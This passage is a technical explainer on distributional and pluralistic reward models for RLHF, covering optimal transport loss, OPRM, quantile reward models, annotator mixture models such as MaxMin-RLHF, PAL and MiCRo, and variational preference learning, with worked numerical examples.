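The optimal transport loss measures how far probability must move between categories to turn the predicted distribution into the actual one. Each amount moved is multiplied by the difference in reward between the two categories, and the loss is the smallest possible total. In Li and colleagues' example, 90% of people find a response helpful and harmless, and 10% find it neutral and harmless. If the model puts the 10% under "not helpful, harmless", the loss is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. If it puts them under "not helpful, harmful", the loss is 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is the same for both errors.

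The rewards affect training, unlike the scores in DPL, so choosing them poorly does more damage. "Not helpful, harmless" and "helpful, harmful" both have a reward of −1. Moving probability between them doesn't change the loss, so the loss can't distinguish a useless but safe refusal from a useful but dangerous answer. People who care about helpfulness and people who care about safety would most want to tell these responses apart.

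The loss also requires the actual share of people who would choose each category for a given response. Suppose 60% of people would call a response helpful and harmless, and 40% would call it not helpful and harmless. If the training data contain these judgments one at a time, predicting the correct 60–40 split gives an average loss of 0.96, while predicting 100% for the majority category gives 0.80. The model would therefore learn to predict the majority category instead of the split. Cross-entropy would recover the 60–40 split from the same data.

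Li and colleagues had no dataset with such shares, so they simulated one from 12,000 pairs in HH-RLHF, using a commercial language model's guesses about public opinion. They asked the model to estimate how a wide range of people would divide between the six categories. For each rejected response, they also gave it the estimate for the chosen one and told it to expect a worse result. They then had it play characters such as a strict scientist and an aggressive politician, and added each character's choice to the shares as one more vote.

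The method trains a chatbot on the average reward of each distribution. The paper includes a proof that the response favoured by more people gets the higher reward, but the proof defines "favoured" as closer to a response that everyone finds helpful and harmless. Under the ordinary meaning of the word, the claim is false. For example, a response that 80% of people find helpful and harmless and 20% find unhelpful and harmful has an average reward of 0.2. A response that everyone finds neutral and harmless gets 0.5, although 80% of people rate it below the first.

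### Reading the distribution from digits

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, a paper from February 2026, returns to learning from comparisons. Its model, OPRM, uses a language model's existing output head. The researchers prompt the model to rate a response from 1 to 9, then take the probability it assigns to each of the nine digits being the next token and rescale these probabilities to add up to 1.

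OPRM's loss is nearly the same as categorical DPL's, but it counts a tie as zero instead of half a win. This matters when annotators find two responses equally good and choose at random. Under DPL's rule, putting both responses at 5 fits these choices perfectly, with a loss of 0.69. Under OPRM's, the two scores always tie, so the predicted chance of either choice is 0 and the loss is infinite. Spreading both responses evenly over the nine digits gives a loss of 0.81. Putting one at 5 and splitting the other evenly between 1 and 9 gives 0.69, the lowest possible value. OPRM's loss can therefore favour two peaks even when nobody feels strongly about either response.

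*IRPM* (2026) also compares random scores, but its reward model writes a critique before giving each score. The model writes several critiques of each response, and training rewards each score according to how it compares with the other response's scores. The spread in a response's scores comes from differences between the model's critiques of it.

OPRM can learn from comparisons alone, but comparisons only rank responses. Any absolute meaning in its scores comes from the language model's earlier training and from the prompt, which describes 1–3 as bad, 4–6 as normal and 7–9 as good. Some of that meaning remains after training on comparisons, since OPRM generally scored good responses above 5 and bad ones below in a test of 200 responses that experts had picked as clearly good or bad.

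To strengthen it, the researchers add optional labels of good, normal or bad. OpenAI's GPT-4o provided most of them, humans checked its labels for tasks such as mathematics and coding, and six experts labelled a set of role-play dialogues. If the chosen response is good and the rejected one bad, a simple version of the loss counts only scores drawn from 7–9 for the chosen response and from 1–3 for the rejected one. All scores within each range count equally, which removes the pressure to move the two responses' scores further apart. The final version restores that pressure by also counting draws from neighbouring scores. With these labels, scores for good responses moved into the 7–9 range and scores for bad ones into the 1–3 range.

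The OPRM paper says that the variance of the output measures the model's confidence and that several peaks can capture disagreement between annotators, but nothing in the loss separates model uncertainty from disagreement. The paper's idea of disagreement is also narrow. In its example, two annotators prefer the same response but disagree about how much better it is, because one calls the rejected response normal and the other calls it bad.

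## Why does the quantile reward model need ratings as well as comparisons?

A categorical model learns a probability for each score on a fixed list, while a quantile model learns the scores at fixed percentiles, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) introduced the Quantile Reward Model (QRM), which learns these scores from numerical ratings and uses comparisons only to set how much each kind of rating counts.

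### The pinball loss

Quantile regression is a statistical method from the 1970s. It trains a model to predict a quantile by penalising errors in one direction more than errors in the other. If q is the prediction for the quantile at level τ, a rating R adds this to the pinball loss:

τ × (R − q) if R is at or above q

(1 − τ) × (q − R) if R is below q

Suppose a response has five ratings of 0.2 and five of 0.9. For the 10% quantile, predicting 0.2 gives a loss of zero on each low rating and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 on each high one, for an average of 0.035. Predicting 0.9 gives a loss of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 on each low rating and zero on each high one, for an average of 0.315.

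| Prediction | Average loss for the 10% quantile | For the median | For the 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.035 | 0.175 | 0.315 |
| 0.55 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| 0.9 | 0.315 | 0.175 | 0.035 |

The best prediction is 0.2 for the 10% quantile and 0.9 for the 90% quantile. Any median from 0.2 to 0.9 is equally good, because half of the ratings lie on each side of it. In general, a small increase in a prediction raises the loss in proportion to 1 − τ for every rating below it and lowers it in proportion to τ for every rating above it. The two effects balance when a share τ of the ratings lies below the prediction.

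A model trained on squared error would predict the average, 0.55, a score that nobody gave. QRM predicts 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95% in steps of 5%. In this example, nine of them would be 0.2 and nine would be 0.9, so the predicted distribution has two peaks. The quantiles don't capture very small minorities, however. If 4% of people rate a response 0 and everyone else rates it 1, all 19 quantiles are 1.

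The ratings don't have to arrive together. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor, Kim and colleagues, 2021) shows that summing the pinball loss over many evenly spaced levels approximates the continuous ranked probability score, a measure of forecast quality. A forecaster scores best on average by reporting the true distribution. A quantile model can therefore learn a 60–40 split from single judgments, whereas the optimal transport loss of Li and colleagues would lead it to predict only the majority view.

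### Why a comparison is not enough

The pinball loss measures the distance between a prediction and a rating, and a comparison doesn't include a rating. One annotator might value response a at 0.9 and response b at 0.1, while another values them at 0.2 and 0.1. Both would choose a, but their ratings would pull its quantiles towards 0.9 and 0.2 respectively.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues that if we can access people's rewards only through comparisons, it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists at all, rather than just a ranking of responses.

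A developer could still train quantiles on comparisons with a different loss. The model could compare each of a's 19 quantiles with each of b's and use the share of pairs in which a's quantile is higher as the predicted chance that a is preferred. But as in the categorical version of DPL, the comparisons would determine at most the order of the scores, not their values.

Comparisons can help estimate a different kind of quantile. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) defines a response's quantile as the chance that a random response from the same language model has a lower reward. This quantile gives the response's rank among other responses, not the range of opinions about it.

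### What QRM learns from each kind of data

QRM extends ArmoRM, a reward model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. ArmoRM predicts one number for each of 19 attributes of a response, such as helpfulness, truthfulness, safety and code readability, and combines the numbers into a single score. QRM predicts a distribution for each attribute rather than one number.

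Both models start from a Llama-3 reward model with 8 billion parameters, which other researchers had trained on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. Dorka freezes this model and uses it only to turn text into features, which he can compute once and store. He then fits a separate linear regression for each of 19 quantiles of each of 19 attributes, 361 in total. Each regression predicts its quantile as a weighted sum of the features. Dorka trains the regressions on ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, using at most 60,000 examples for each attribute.

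The second stage freezes the regressions and trains a gating network, a small neural network that sets the weight of each attribute. The network takes only the prompt as input, so it can give safety more weight for a dangerous request and less for a mathematics problem. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. QRM also uses ArmoRM's correction, which subtracts part of the verbosity score from the other attributes' scores, because ratings of most attributes tend to rise with verbosity.

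The gating network learns from pairwise comparisons in ten datasets. For each comparison, QRM computes the mean of each response's final distribution, and the Bradley-Terry loss compares the two means. Suppose there are only two attributes:

| | Mean helpfulness | Mean safety |
|---|---|---|
| Response a | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Response b | 0.5 | 0.9 |

With equal weights, response a scores 0.55 and response b scores 0.70. If an annotator picks response a, training raises the weight of helpfulness for prompts like this one. Response a scores higher than response b once that weight passes two thirds.

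Training on the comparison can't change the quantiles of either attribute, and widening a distribution around the same mean leaves the loss unchanged. A surprising choice only shifts weight from one attribute to another in QRM, whereas it widens the predicted distributions in a mean-variance model.

The weights also don't measure how many people care about each attribute. Scores between 0 and 1 are too close together to predict a strong preference, so Wang and colleagues multiply the difference between the two scores by a learned factor before applying the logistic function. With this factor at its starting value of 100, fitting a 60–40 split in favour of response a would require a helpfulness weight of 0.67, and fitting a 95–5 split would require 0.70. Both are close to the weight at which the two responses tie, although the shares of people are very different.

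### Quantiles that cross

Since Dorka fits each quantile separately, the predicted quantiles can be in the wrong order. Suppose a feature x runs from 0 to 1 in the training data, and the regressions predict 0.2 + 0.5x for the 25% quantile and 0.5 + 0.2x for the 75% quantile. The two lines meet at x = 1. For a new response with x = 1.2, the model predicts 0.80 for the 25% quantile and 0.74 for the 75% quantile, but a 25% quantile can't be higher than a 75% quantile.

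*Diffusion Reward Models* lists crossing among QRM's weaknesses, along with unstable estimates at the ends of the distribution. Crossing can be fixed simply by sorting the predicted quantiles. Fakoor and colleagues prove that sorting never increases the total pinball loss, and reduces it whenever it changes the order. Dorka doesn't describe sorting the quantiles. If the quantiles of every attribute were in order, their weighted averages would be too.

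Another remedy is a model whose quantiles can't cross. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) learns a single function that always rises with the quantile level. Its reward models score the steps of a mathematical solution by the solution's chance of ending in a correct answer. Where those models already ranked solutions reliably, the new method gave considerably better calibrated probabilities than quantile regression.

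### Averaging quantiles is not mixing distributions

QRM computes the final distribution one level at a time. If gₘ is the weight of attribute m and Qₘ(τ) is its quantile at level τ, the final quantile is

Q(τ) = g₁ × Q₁(τ) + … + g₁₉ × Q₁₉(τ)

This formula averages scores rather than probabilities, so the result is not a mixture distribution, although Dorka calls it one and argues that the model can represent conflicting preferences as separate peaks.

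Suppose every helpfulness rating of a response is 0.9, every safety rating is 0.1, and both attributes have a weight of one half. All 19 final quantiles are then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the distribution has a single peak at 0.5. A true mixture would have half its probability at 0.1 and half at 0.9. Both distributions have a mean of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0 for QRM's average and 0.4 for the mixture.

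Statisticians know this difference well from combining forecasts. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, describes it using curves that show the share of outcomes below each value. Mixing averages these curves vertically, while quantile averaging averages them horizontally. Both give the same mean, but quantile averaging leaves out the spread caused by differences between the forecasts' means. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) notes that quantile averaging also preserves the forecasts' common shape, so an average of bell curves is also a bell curve.

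Fakoor and colleagues compare quantile averaging with mixing, using two bell curves, one with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25 and the other with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5. With equal weights, quantile averaging gives a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.375, while the mixture has two peaks and a standard deviation of 1.08.

Quantile averaging often works well in forecasting, and simple versions of it have won several competitions, according to Fakoor and colleagues. Different forecasts of tomorrow's electricity demand all estimate the same number, so the differences between them are partly errors that averaging can cancel. But a gap between a response's helpfulness and its safety is a real difference between two qualities, so averaging it away removes information.

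Replacing the averaged quantiles with a true mixture wouldn't change how the gating network is trained, because both have the same mean. It also wouldn't change any ranking by the mean, including the one used for QRM's score on the benchmark RewardBench, which is slightly higher than ArmoRM's. It would matter for the risk-averse scoring that Dorka uses to train a chatbot, because a conflict between attributes doesn't lower a score computed from averaged quantiles.

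QRM can still produce two peaks if the ratings of a single attribute have two peaks. If half of the helpfulness ratings are 0.2 and half are 0.9, while every safety rating is 0.5, weighting the two attributes equally gives one peak at 0.35 and another at 0.70.

When people disagree on several attributes, QRM's formula implicitly assumes that those who give low ratings on one attribute also give low ratings on the others. Suppose helpfulness and safety have equal weight, and for each attribute, half of people rate a response 0 and half rate it 1. QRM combines the low quantiles with each other and the high quantiles with each other, which puts half of the final probability at 0 and half at 1. This is correct if the people who find the response unhelpful also find it unsafe. But if they find it safe and the others find it unsafe, everyone's weighted score is 0.5. Separate regressions for each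 attribute can't distinguish these cases.

A developer could turn QRM's output into a true mixture by drawing an attribute at random according to the weights, and then drawing one of that attribute's quantiles. The score distribution for the helpful but unsafe response would then have peaks at 0.1 and 0.9, even if everyone agreed that the response was helpful and unsafe. The peaks would represent two groups of people only if each person judged by a single attribute and each weight equalled the share of people who judged by it, but the gating network's weights are not those shares.

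### What the spread of one attribute means

The ten ratings in the pinball example could come from ten people rating the same response, or from ten similar responses with one rating each. If the frozen features don't distinguish those ten responses, the regression learns the same two peaks in both cases, even though in the second case everyone might agree that five of the responses are good and five are bad.

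Dorka says QRM is meant to model the randomness that more data can't remove. More ratings of similar responses wouldn't remove this spread in scores, but better features could, so the spread doesn't have to come from disagreement or inconsistent annotators. Freezing the features may make the problem worse, because the original reward model learned them to predict a single score.

The ratings come from eight datasets, and many of them don't come from people:

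| Dataset | Attributes | Source of the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 5, including helpfulness and coherence | 200 annotators in the US |
| UltraFeedback | 5, including honesty and truthfulness | GPT-4 |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 5, including style and readability | Language model judges |

The other four attributes are a safe-or-unsafe label and three overall quality scores. Language models therefore supplied the ratings for at least ten of the 19 attributes. Wang and colleagues keep similar attributes from different datasets separate because different judges rated them by different rules. Each response normally has ratings only from its own dataset, so the data would rarely show how a person's views of helpfulness and safety are related, even if the regressions could use this information.

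Variation in a language model's ratings is a poor substitute for variation between people's ratings. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) had language models rate 1,000 examples from HelpSteer2, then compared the spread of each model's probabilities over the possible ratings with the spread of the human ratings. The two spreads were weakly correlated for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and uncorrelated for complexity and verbosity.

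A single human rating also reveals little about the range of opinions. HelpSteer2 ratings run from 0 to 4 in the original numbering. *Diffusion Reward Models* reports that 43% of responses received helpfulness ratings at least two points apart, and 24% received both low and high ratings. *Poolwise* (2026) measures how reliably one HelpSteer2 annotator's ratings reflect the others'. The reliability is 0.62 for helpfulness but only 0.26 for coherence, so much of the spread in coherence ratings may depend on who rated the response.

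Dorka later released a larger version of QRM, with 27 billion parameters, that predicts only the five attributes of HelpSteer2, which replaces the language models' ratings with human ones. But a model trained on the original release of HelpSteer2 would miss the strongest disagreements between raters, as URM would.

### Several ratings, or none

As future work, Dorka suggests training on conflicting annotations of the same response. The method would hardly need to change, because each annotator's rating would add another term to the pinball loss. No one appears to have published a quantile reward model trained this way. Zhang and colleagues trained on every annotator's HelpSteer2 ratings, but with categorical and mean-variance heads.

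Research on offensive and hateful text offers some encouragement. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) compares models that predict the whole distribution of human ratings with models that predict only its variance. The distribution models often tracked the actual variance better, although a variance model did slightly better at one task on a dataset of offensive text. The distribution model that performed worst, particularly on a dataset with five possible ratings, used a loss that, unlike the pinball loss, ignores the distance between ratings.

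Researchers have also applied quantile methods to reward models that judge partial solutions to mathematics problems, as in *Know What You Don't Know* (2025). These reward models predict the chance that a language model will reach the correct answer from a given point in the solution. Researchers can estimate that chance by having the language model finish the solution many times and counting how often it succeeds, so they can train the reward model without human ratings.

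For human preferences, the closest attempt to do without ratings is in *Diffusion Reward Models*. Its head gradually turns random noise into a possible score, and repeating this many times produces a distribution without a fixed list of scores or quantiles. One version learns from the same collection of ratings as ArmoRM and generates scores for all 19 attributes together, so in principle it can represent how ratings of two attributes vary together, at least where the same examples have ratings for both.

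Another version learns from comparisons, so the researchers had to invent the missing ratings. They gave the chosen response a target of 0.5 and the rejected one a target of −0.5. A Bradley-Terry term in the loss also pushes the chosen response's score above the other's. If annotators find two responses equally good and choose between them at random, each response receives a target of 0.5 half of the time and −0.5 the other half, so the distribution of its targets has two peaks. A response that half of people love and half hate would receive the same targets when compared with a mediocre one.

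## How do mixture models find groups of annotators?

Mixture models sort annotators into groups by the kind of response each one consistently chooses, and learn a reward function for each group, without any labels for who belongs where. This requires more than one choice from each annotator. Suppose half of the annotators who compare two responses pick the first and half pick the second. They may all be guessing, or they may belong to two groups with opposite tastes. Several choices from each annotator can distinguish these cases, because people with firm tastes keep choosing the same kind of response.

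### A weighted average of Bradley-Terry models

If group k has the reward function rₖ and makes up a share wₖ of the annotators, the chance that a random annotator prefers a to b is the weighted average over the groups:

P(a preferred to b) = Σₖ wₖ × σ(rₖ(a) − rₖ(b))

A mixture can fit data that a single set of scores can't. In the earlier Borda count example, a mixture of two groups reproduces all three preference shares almost exactly. One group, with 60% of annotators, scores response a far above b and c, the other 40% score it far below them, and everyone scores b above c by 2.2.

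However, a mixture has no advantage on a single pair until it has some evidence about the annotator. Suppose two groups are equally large, and the first picks the more detailed of two answers 80% of the time and the second 30% of the time. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, prove that when groups differ like this, a single Bradley-Terry model has an error that remains however flexible the model is. They measure this error against a model that knows each annotator's group, which would have an average loss of 0.56 here. The best single model predicts 55% for everyone and has a loss of 0.69. The mixture also predicts 55% for an unknown annotator, so it has the same loss.

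### Sorting annotators and refitting rewards

To fit a group's reward function, you need to know who belongs to the group, and to work out who belongs to it, you need its reward function. Expectation-maximization, a standard algorithm for mixtures, alternates between the two problems. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, apply it to language models that learn directly from comparisons, but the steps are the same for reward models:

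1. Start with K different reward functions and equal weights.
2. For each annotator and each group, multiply together the probabilities that the group's reward function gives to the annotator's choices, and then multiply by the group's weight. Divide each result by the total over all groups to get the annotator's chance of belonging to each one.
3. Set each group's weight to the average of these chances. Refit its reward function to everyone's choices, multiplying the loss on each comparison by the annotator's chance of belonging to the group.
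4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

If an annotator picks the detailed answer once, the chance that they belong to the first group is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) = 0.73. If they pick it three times out of three, the chance is 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.3³) = 0.95. Now suppose four annotators each make three choices:

| Detailed answers picked | Chance of belonging to the first group |
|---|---|
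| 3 of 3 | 0.95 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.18 |
| 0 of 3 | 0.02 |

Step 3 lowers the first group's weight from 0.50 to 0.46, the average of the four chances. Refitting leaves the first group's rate of picking detailed answers at 80% and lowers the second group's from 30% to 25%. With further rounds, the weights become equal and the rates converge to 79% and 21%.

Collecting several choices from each annotator makes the sorting more accurate. With the original rates of 80% and 30%, assigning each annotator to the likelier group would be right 75% of the time after one choice, 84% after three and 96% after ten. Several choices per annotator also provide the evidence that groups exist. If everyone picked the detailed answer 55% of the time, 17% of annotators would pick it three times out of three, but with these two groups, 27% do. With only one choice each, a uniform population and a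 two-group population would produce identical data. Chidambaram and colleagues prove a similar result for linear reward functions.

The reward functions must differ at the start. If they are identical, every annotator belongs equally to every group, so refitting produces identical functions again. Chidambaram and colleagues' pseudocode starts from K copies of one language model, so some randomness in training must first separate them.

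Alternating between the two steps also pools data from annotators in the same group. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) compares this approach with methods that first fit a separate model to each user and then group the users. When each user gave little feedback, alternating recovered the groups better.

Expectation-maximization can also treat disagreement as error. In *RE-PO* (2025), the hidden variable is whether a recorded choice is correct, and the algorithm estimates each annotator's reliability. An annotator with a reliability of 0.2 follows the one true reward function 20% of the time and its opposite 80% of the time. A minority with opposite tastes would therefore look like unreliable annotators.

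### MaxMin-RLHF: one group per annotator

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) also write the chance of a choice as a weighted average over groups, but they train the model with a simpler algorithm. It assigns each annotator entirely to the group whose reward function makes that annotator's choices most probable. It then refits each group's reward model to its members' choices with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The data must show which choices came from the same annotator, though anonymous codes are enough.

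MaxMin-RLHF doesn't account for the size of the groups when it assigns annotators to them. If only 10% of annotators belong to the group that likes detail, someone who picks one detailed answer has a 23% chance of belonging to that group, but MaxMin-RLHF would still assign them to it.

All-or-nothing assignment can also create groups out of noise. Suppose every annotator is indifferent to detail and makes three choices at random. Half of them will pick the detailed answer two or three times. The algorithm can put these annotators in one group and the rest in another, and refitting then gives rates of 75% and 25%. Nobody changes group in the next round, so the false division is permanent. Expectation-maximization uses graded chances, so its next round would narrow the rates to 68% and 32%, and later rounds would bring both towards 50%. More choices per annotator reduce the problem. With 100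 each, the false groups would have rates of about 54% and 46%.

In their largest experiments, Chakraborty and colleagues mixed 60 simulated annotators from two equal groups and trained two reward models. After four rounds, the algorithm had sorted every annotator into the correct group on all three datasets. But GPT-4 simulated the annotators using fixed instructions, which probably made them much more consistent than people, and the researchers gave the algorithm the correct number of groups.

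MaxMin-RLHF then trains the chatbot to raise the average reward of whichever group currently has the lowest. This requires comparing rewards between groups, but adding a constant to all of one group's scores fits the data equally well and can change which group counts as worst off. Chidambaram and colleagues instead compare each group's regret, which is how much less reward the group gets than it would from a chatbot trained for that group alone. The constant doesn't affect regret because it cancels out when one reward is subtracted from the other.

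### PAL: each user as a blend

Real annotators may not fall into groups. In the example with four annotators, two groups with rates of 79% and 21% reproduce the counts exactly, but so does a population whose rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, describe each user as a blend of K prototypes, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. In one version of the model, PAL-A, each prototype is an ideal point in a space of responses, and a user prefers responses close to their own blend of these points. In the other, PAL-B, each prototype amounts to a reward function, and a user's reward is the weighted average of the prototypes' rewards. With the logistic function, the chance that user i prefers a to b is

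P(i prefers a to b) = σ(Σₖ wᵢₖ × (rₖ(a) − rₖ(b)))

This formula averages the rewards, whereas a mixture averages the probabilities. Suppose that on three similar pairs, one prototype scores the detailed answer 3 points higher and the other scores it 3 points lower. In PAL, a user with equal weights has mixed tastes, so they are indifferent on each pair and have a 12.5% chance of picking the detailed answer all three times. In a mixture, equal weights mean that the annotator is equally likely to belong to either group. Because they either strongly prefer the detailed answers or strongly prefer the others, the chance is 43%.

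PAL doesn't need to infer a hidden group, so training adjusts the prototypes, the users' weights and the shared mapping of responses together. It needs user identities because each user has their own weights. For a new user, the developer learns K weights from a few comparisons and keeps everything else fixed. In the published version of the paper, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that, with enough users and a linear mapping, the number of comparisons needed from each user grows with K rather than with the much larger number of features. They also point out that the model fails for people outside the range of the prototypes. For example, no blend of prototypes can represent someone whose preference for brevity is stronger than in any of them.

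### MiCRo: weights that depend on the prompt

Shen and colleagues designed MiCRo for datasets without annotator identities. It returns to averaging probabilities, but a small network called a router sets the weights from the prompt, x:

P(a preferred to b) = Σₖ wₖ(x) × σ(rₖ(a) − rₖ(b))

The loss treats each comparison separately, so it can't use the consistency of one person's choices, and the groups must come from differences between prompts and responses. Each reward function is a linear head on a frozen reward model with 3 billion parameters. This avoids training several complete reward models, which *MPO* (2025) lists among the drawbacks of MaxMin-RLHF.

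The researchers subtract 0.5 times the entropy of the weights from the loss to prevent one head from dominating. This strongly favors equal weights. With ten heads, the entropy term raises the loss by 1.15 if one head gets all the weight instead of an equal share, while replacing a coin flip with a perfect prediction lowers the loss by only 0.69.

In the main experiments, MiCRo could discover groups of comparisons that shared an attribute, not groups of people. Shen and colleagues used HelpSteer2's ratings to compare each pair of responses separately on five attributes, so one response might win on helpfulness and lose on verbosity. They pooled the comparisons without the attribute labels and left out pairs where every attribute favoured the same response. They did the same with RPR, a dataset with nine attributes such as factual accuracy and humour. They used five heads for HelpSteer2 and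 ten for RPR.

A second stage trains the router to use extra context, such as a request for a technically accurate explanation. It needs only about 50 comparisons for each attribute. For each comparison, the algorithm multiplies every head's weight by e^(−loss/τ) and rescales the weights to add up to 1, and the router learns to predict the resulting weights. If τ were 1, this would match step 2 of expectation-maximization, and two equally weighted heads that assigned probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 to the actual choice would get new weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The researchers set τ to 0.001 or 0.0001, which gives nearly all the weight to the head that predicted the choice best. The router therefore learns roughly how often each head predicts best in each kind of context.

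### Attributes are not groups

ArmoRM, the model that QRM extends, also weights its components according to the prompt, a design called a mixture of experts. But its components are the 19 rated attributes, not groups of people. In the table, Δₖ is the difference between the two responses' scores on component k.

| Model | Predicted chance of a choice | Weights depend on | Components | Annotator identities |
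|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | Σₖ wₖ × σ(Δₖ) | Size of each group | 2 groups | Needed |
| PAL-B | σ(Σₖ wₖ × Δₖ) | The user | 2 prototypes on Reddit summaries | Needed |
| MiCRo | Σₖ wₖ × σ(Δₖ) | The prompt and context | 5 or 10 heads | Not needed |
| ArmoRM (without its scaling factor) | σ(Σₖ wₖ × Δₖ) | The prompt | 19 attributes | Not needed |

Suppose response a is 3 points better than response b on helpfulness and 3 points worse on safety. With equal weights, ArmoRM scores the two responses equally and predicts that 50% of people prefer a. A mixture of two equal groups, one caring only about helpfulness and the other only about safety, also predicts 50%. Unlike ArmoRM, the mixture represents disagreement between people, because the first group has a 95% chance of picking a and the second has a 95% chance of picking b.

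### How many groups?

All of these methods require choosing the number of groups, prototypes or heads in advance. With too few, different groups have to share a reward function, and with only one, the mixture is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Training loss isn't enough to choose the number, because adding a group never makes the best possible fit to the training data worse.

Statisticians often use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), as in *Model-based clustering using a new mixture of circular regressions* (2026). They fit the model with different numbers of groups and choose the number that gives the lowest value of

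BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + log(n) × number of parameters

where n is the number of observations. BIC works well for small models. *TRAIL-IRL* (2026) tests it on a mixture of reward functions for sequences of actions, and every error in the simulations was one class too many. But it is unsuitable for reward models with thousands of parameters per group. With 10,000 comparisons, a second linear head with 3,000 parameters would add about 27,600 to the penalty. Going from coin flips to perfect predictions would lower the first term by only about 13,900, so BIC would always choose one group.

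Another way to choose the number of groups is to plot the model's fit for each number and look for where it levels off. *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* (2026), which groups people by how they rank items, found that this gave no clear answer in about a quarter of the experiments. A model that infers the number of groups found the correct number, three, in 26 of 30 simulated datasets of one kind and 28 of 30 of another.

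Chen and colleagues recommend using cross-validation to choose the number of prototypes with which PAL best predicts comparisons left out of training. They tested this idea on simulated users who each had one of up to six interests, such as art or mathematics. Accuracy approached 100% as the number of prototypes reached the true number of interests, if each user had answered enough questions.

Too many groups can split one real group into near-copies, as happened with MiCRo's ten heads for RPR. Six heads' predictions mostly matched the comparisons on creativity, storytelling and humour and contradicted those on clarity and scientific rigour. Three others did roughly the reverse, and one did fairly well on most attributes. Shen and colleagues found that extra heads did little harm in the first stage, since the best head for each attribute stayed about as good. But the router then needed more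 labelled comparisons to learn when to use each head. The researchers suggest merging heads whose predictions are highly correlated on data held out from training.

When the model has to learn weights for each person, extra groups also require more choices per person. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, a model with several prototypes could predict worse than a model with one if each user had made too few choices.

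On real comparisons of Reddit summaries, PAL was about 59% accurate with one, five or ten prototypes. Chen and colleagues suggest that the data contained little disagreement. The people who collected the comparisons had given annotators strict criteria and kept only annotators who agreed with the researchers often enough.

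## How do variational models infer one user's preferences?

PAL fits a separate set of weights to each user's choices. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a neural network that takes a few of a user's choices and outputs a description of that user. This method, Variational Preference Learning (VPL), uses the same network for everyone, so a new user requires no further training. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) compares how long different methods take to infer a user's preferences once a language model has processed the user's comparisons. VPL took 0.2 milliseconds per user, while PAL and two other methods that fit weights took 83 to 114 milliseconds.

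### From choices to a user vector

VPL has an encoder and a reward model. The encoder reads several comparisons from one user, including which response the user picked, and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the latent user vector. These define a normal distribution over the vectors the user might have. The reward model takes a response and a vector z drawn from this distribution, and returns the score r(a, z). The Bradley-Terry model then gives the chance that this user prefers a to b:

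P(a preferred to b, given z) = σ(r(a, z) − r(b, z))

For example, the vector could be a single number, z, and the reward model could score a detailed answer 3z points above a brief one. A user with z = 1 would then pick the detailed answer 95% of the time, and a user with z = −1 would pick it 5% of the time. The training data doesn't have to specify that users differ over detail or how many groups there are, because training gives the numbers in the vector whatever meaning helps to predict choices.

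Like MaxMin-RLHF, VPL needs data that show which choices came from the same person. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) point out that this information is often unavailable. Their alternative, designed for robot control, looks for the main directions in which chosen options differ from rejected ones. Only the new user has to make several choices, which the method uses to set the weight of each direction.

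### A likelihood and a penalty

A good model makes each user's choices, y, as probable as possible. Since the user's vector is unknown, the probability of the choices is an average over all vectors:

P(y) = average of P(y given z), with z drawn from p

Here p is the prior, the distribution of vectors before the model has read any choices. It is usually a standard bell curve for each number. This average has no simple formula, and most draws from the prior fit any one user badly. VPL therefore draws from the encoder's distribution, q, and corrects for the change by weighting each draw:

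P(y) = average of P(y given z) × p(z) / q(z), with z drawn from q

The log of an average is never less than the average of the logs, so

log P(y) ≥ average of log P(y given z) − KL(q, p)

where KL(q, p) is the KL divergence of the encoder's distribution from the prior. VPL raises the right-hand side, which can never exceed the true log-probability. Put as a loss to minimise, with an adjustable weight β on the second term, this becomes

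loss = average of −log σ(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z)) + β × KL(q, p)

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and the second is a penalty for describing a user as different from the prior. With a standard bell curve as the prior, a number with mean m and standard deviation s adds ½ × (m² + s² − 1 − log s²) to the penalty:

| Mean | Standard deviation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
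| 0 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.32 |

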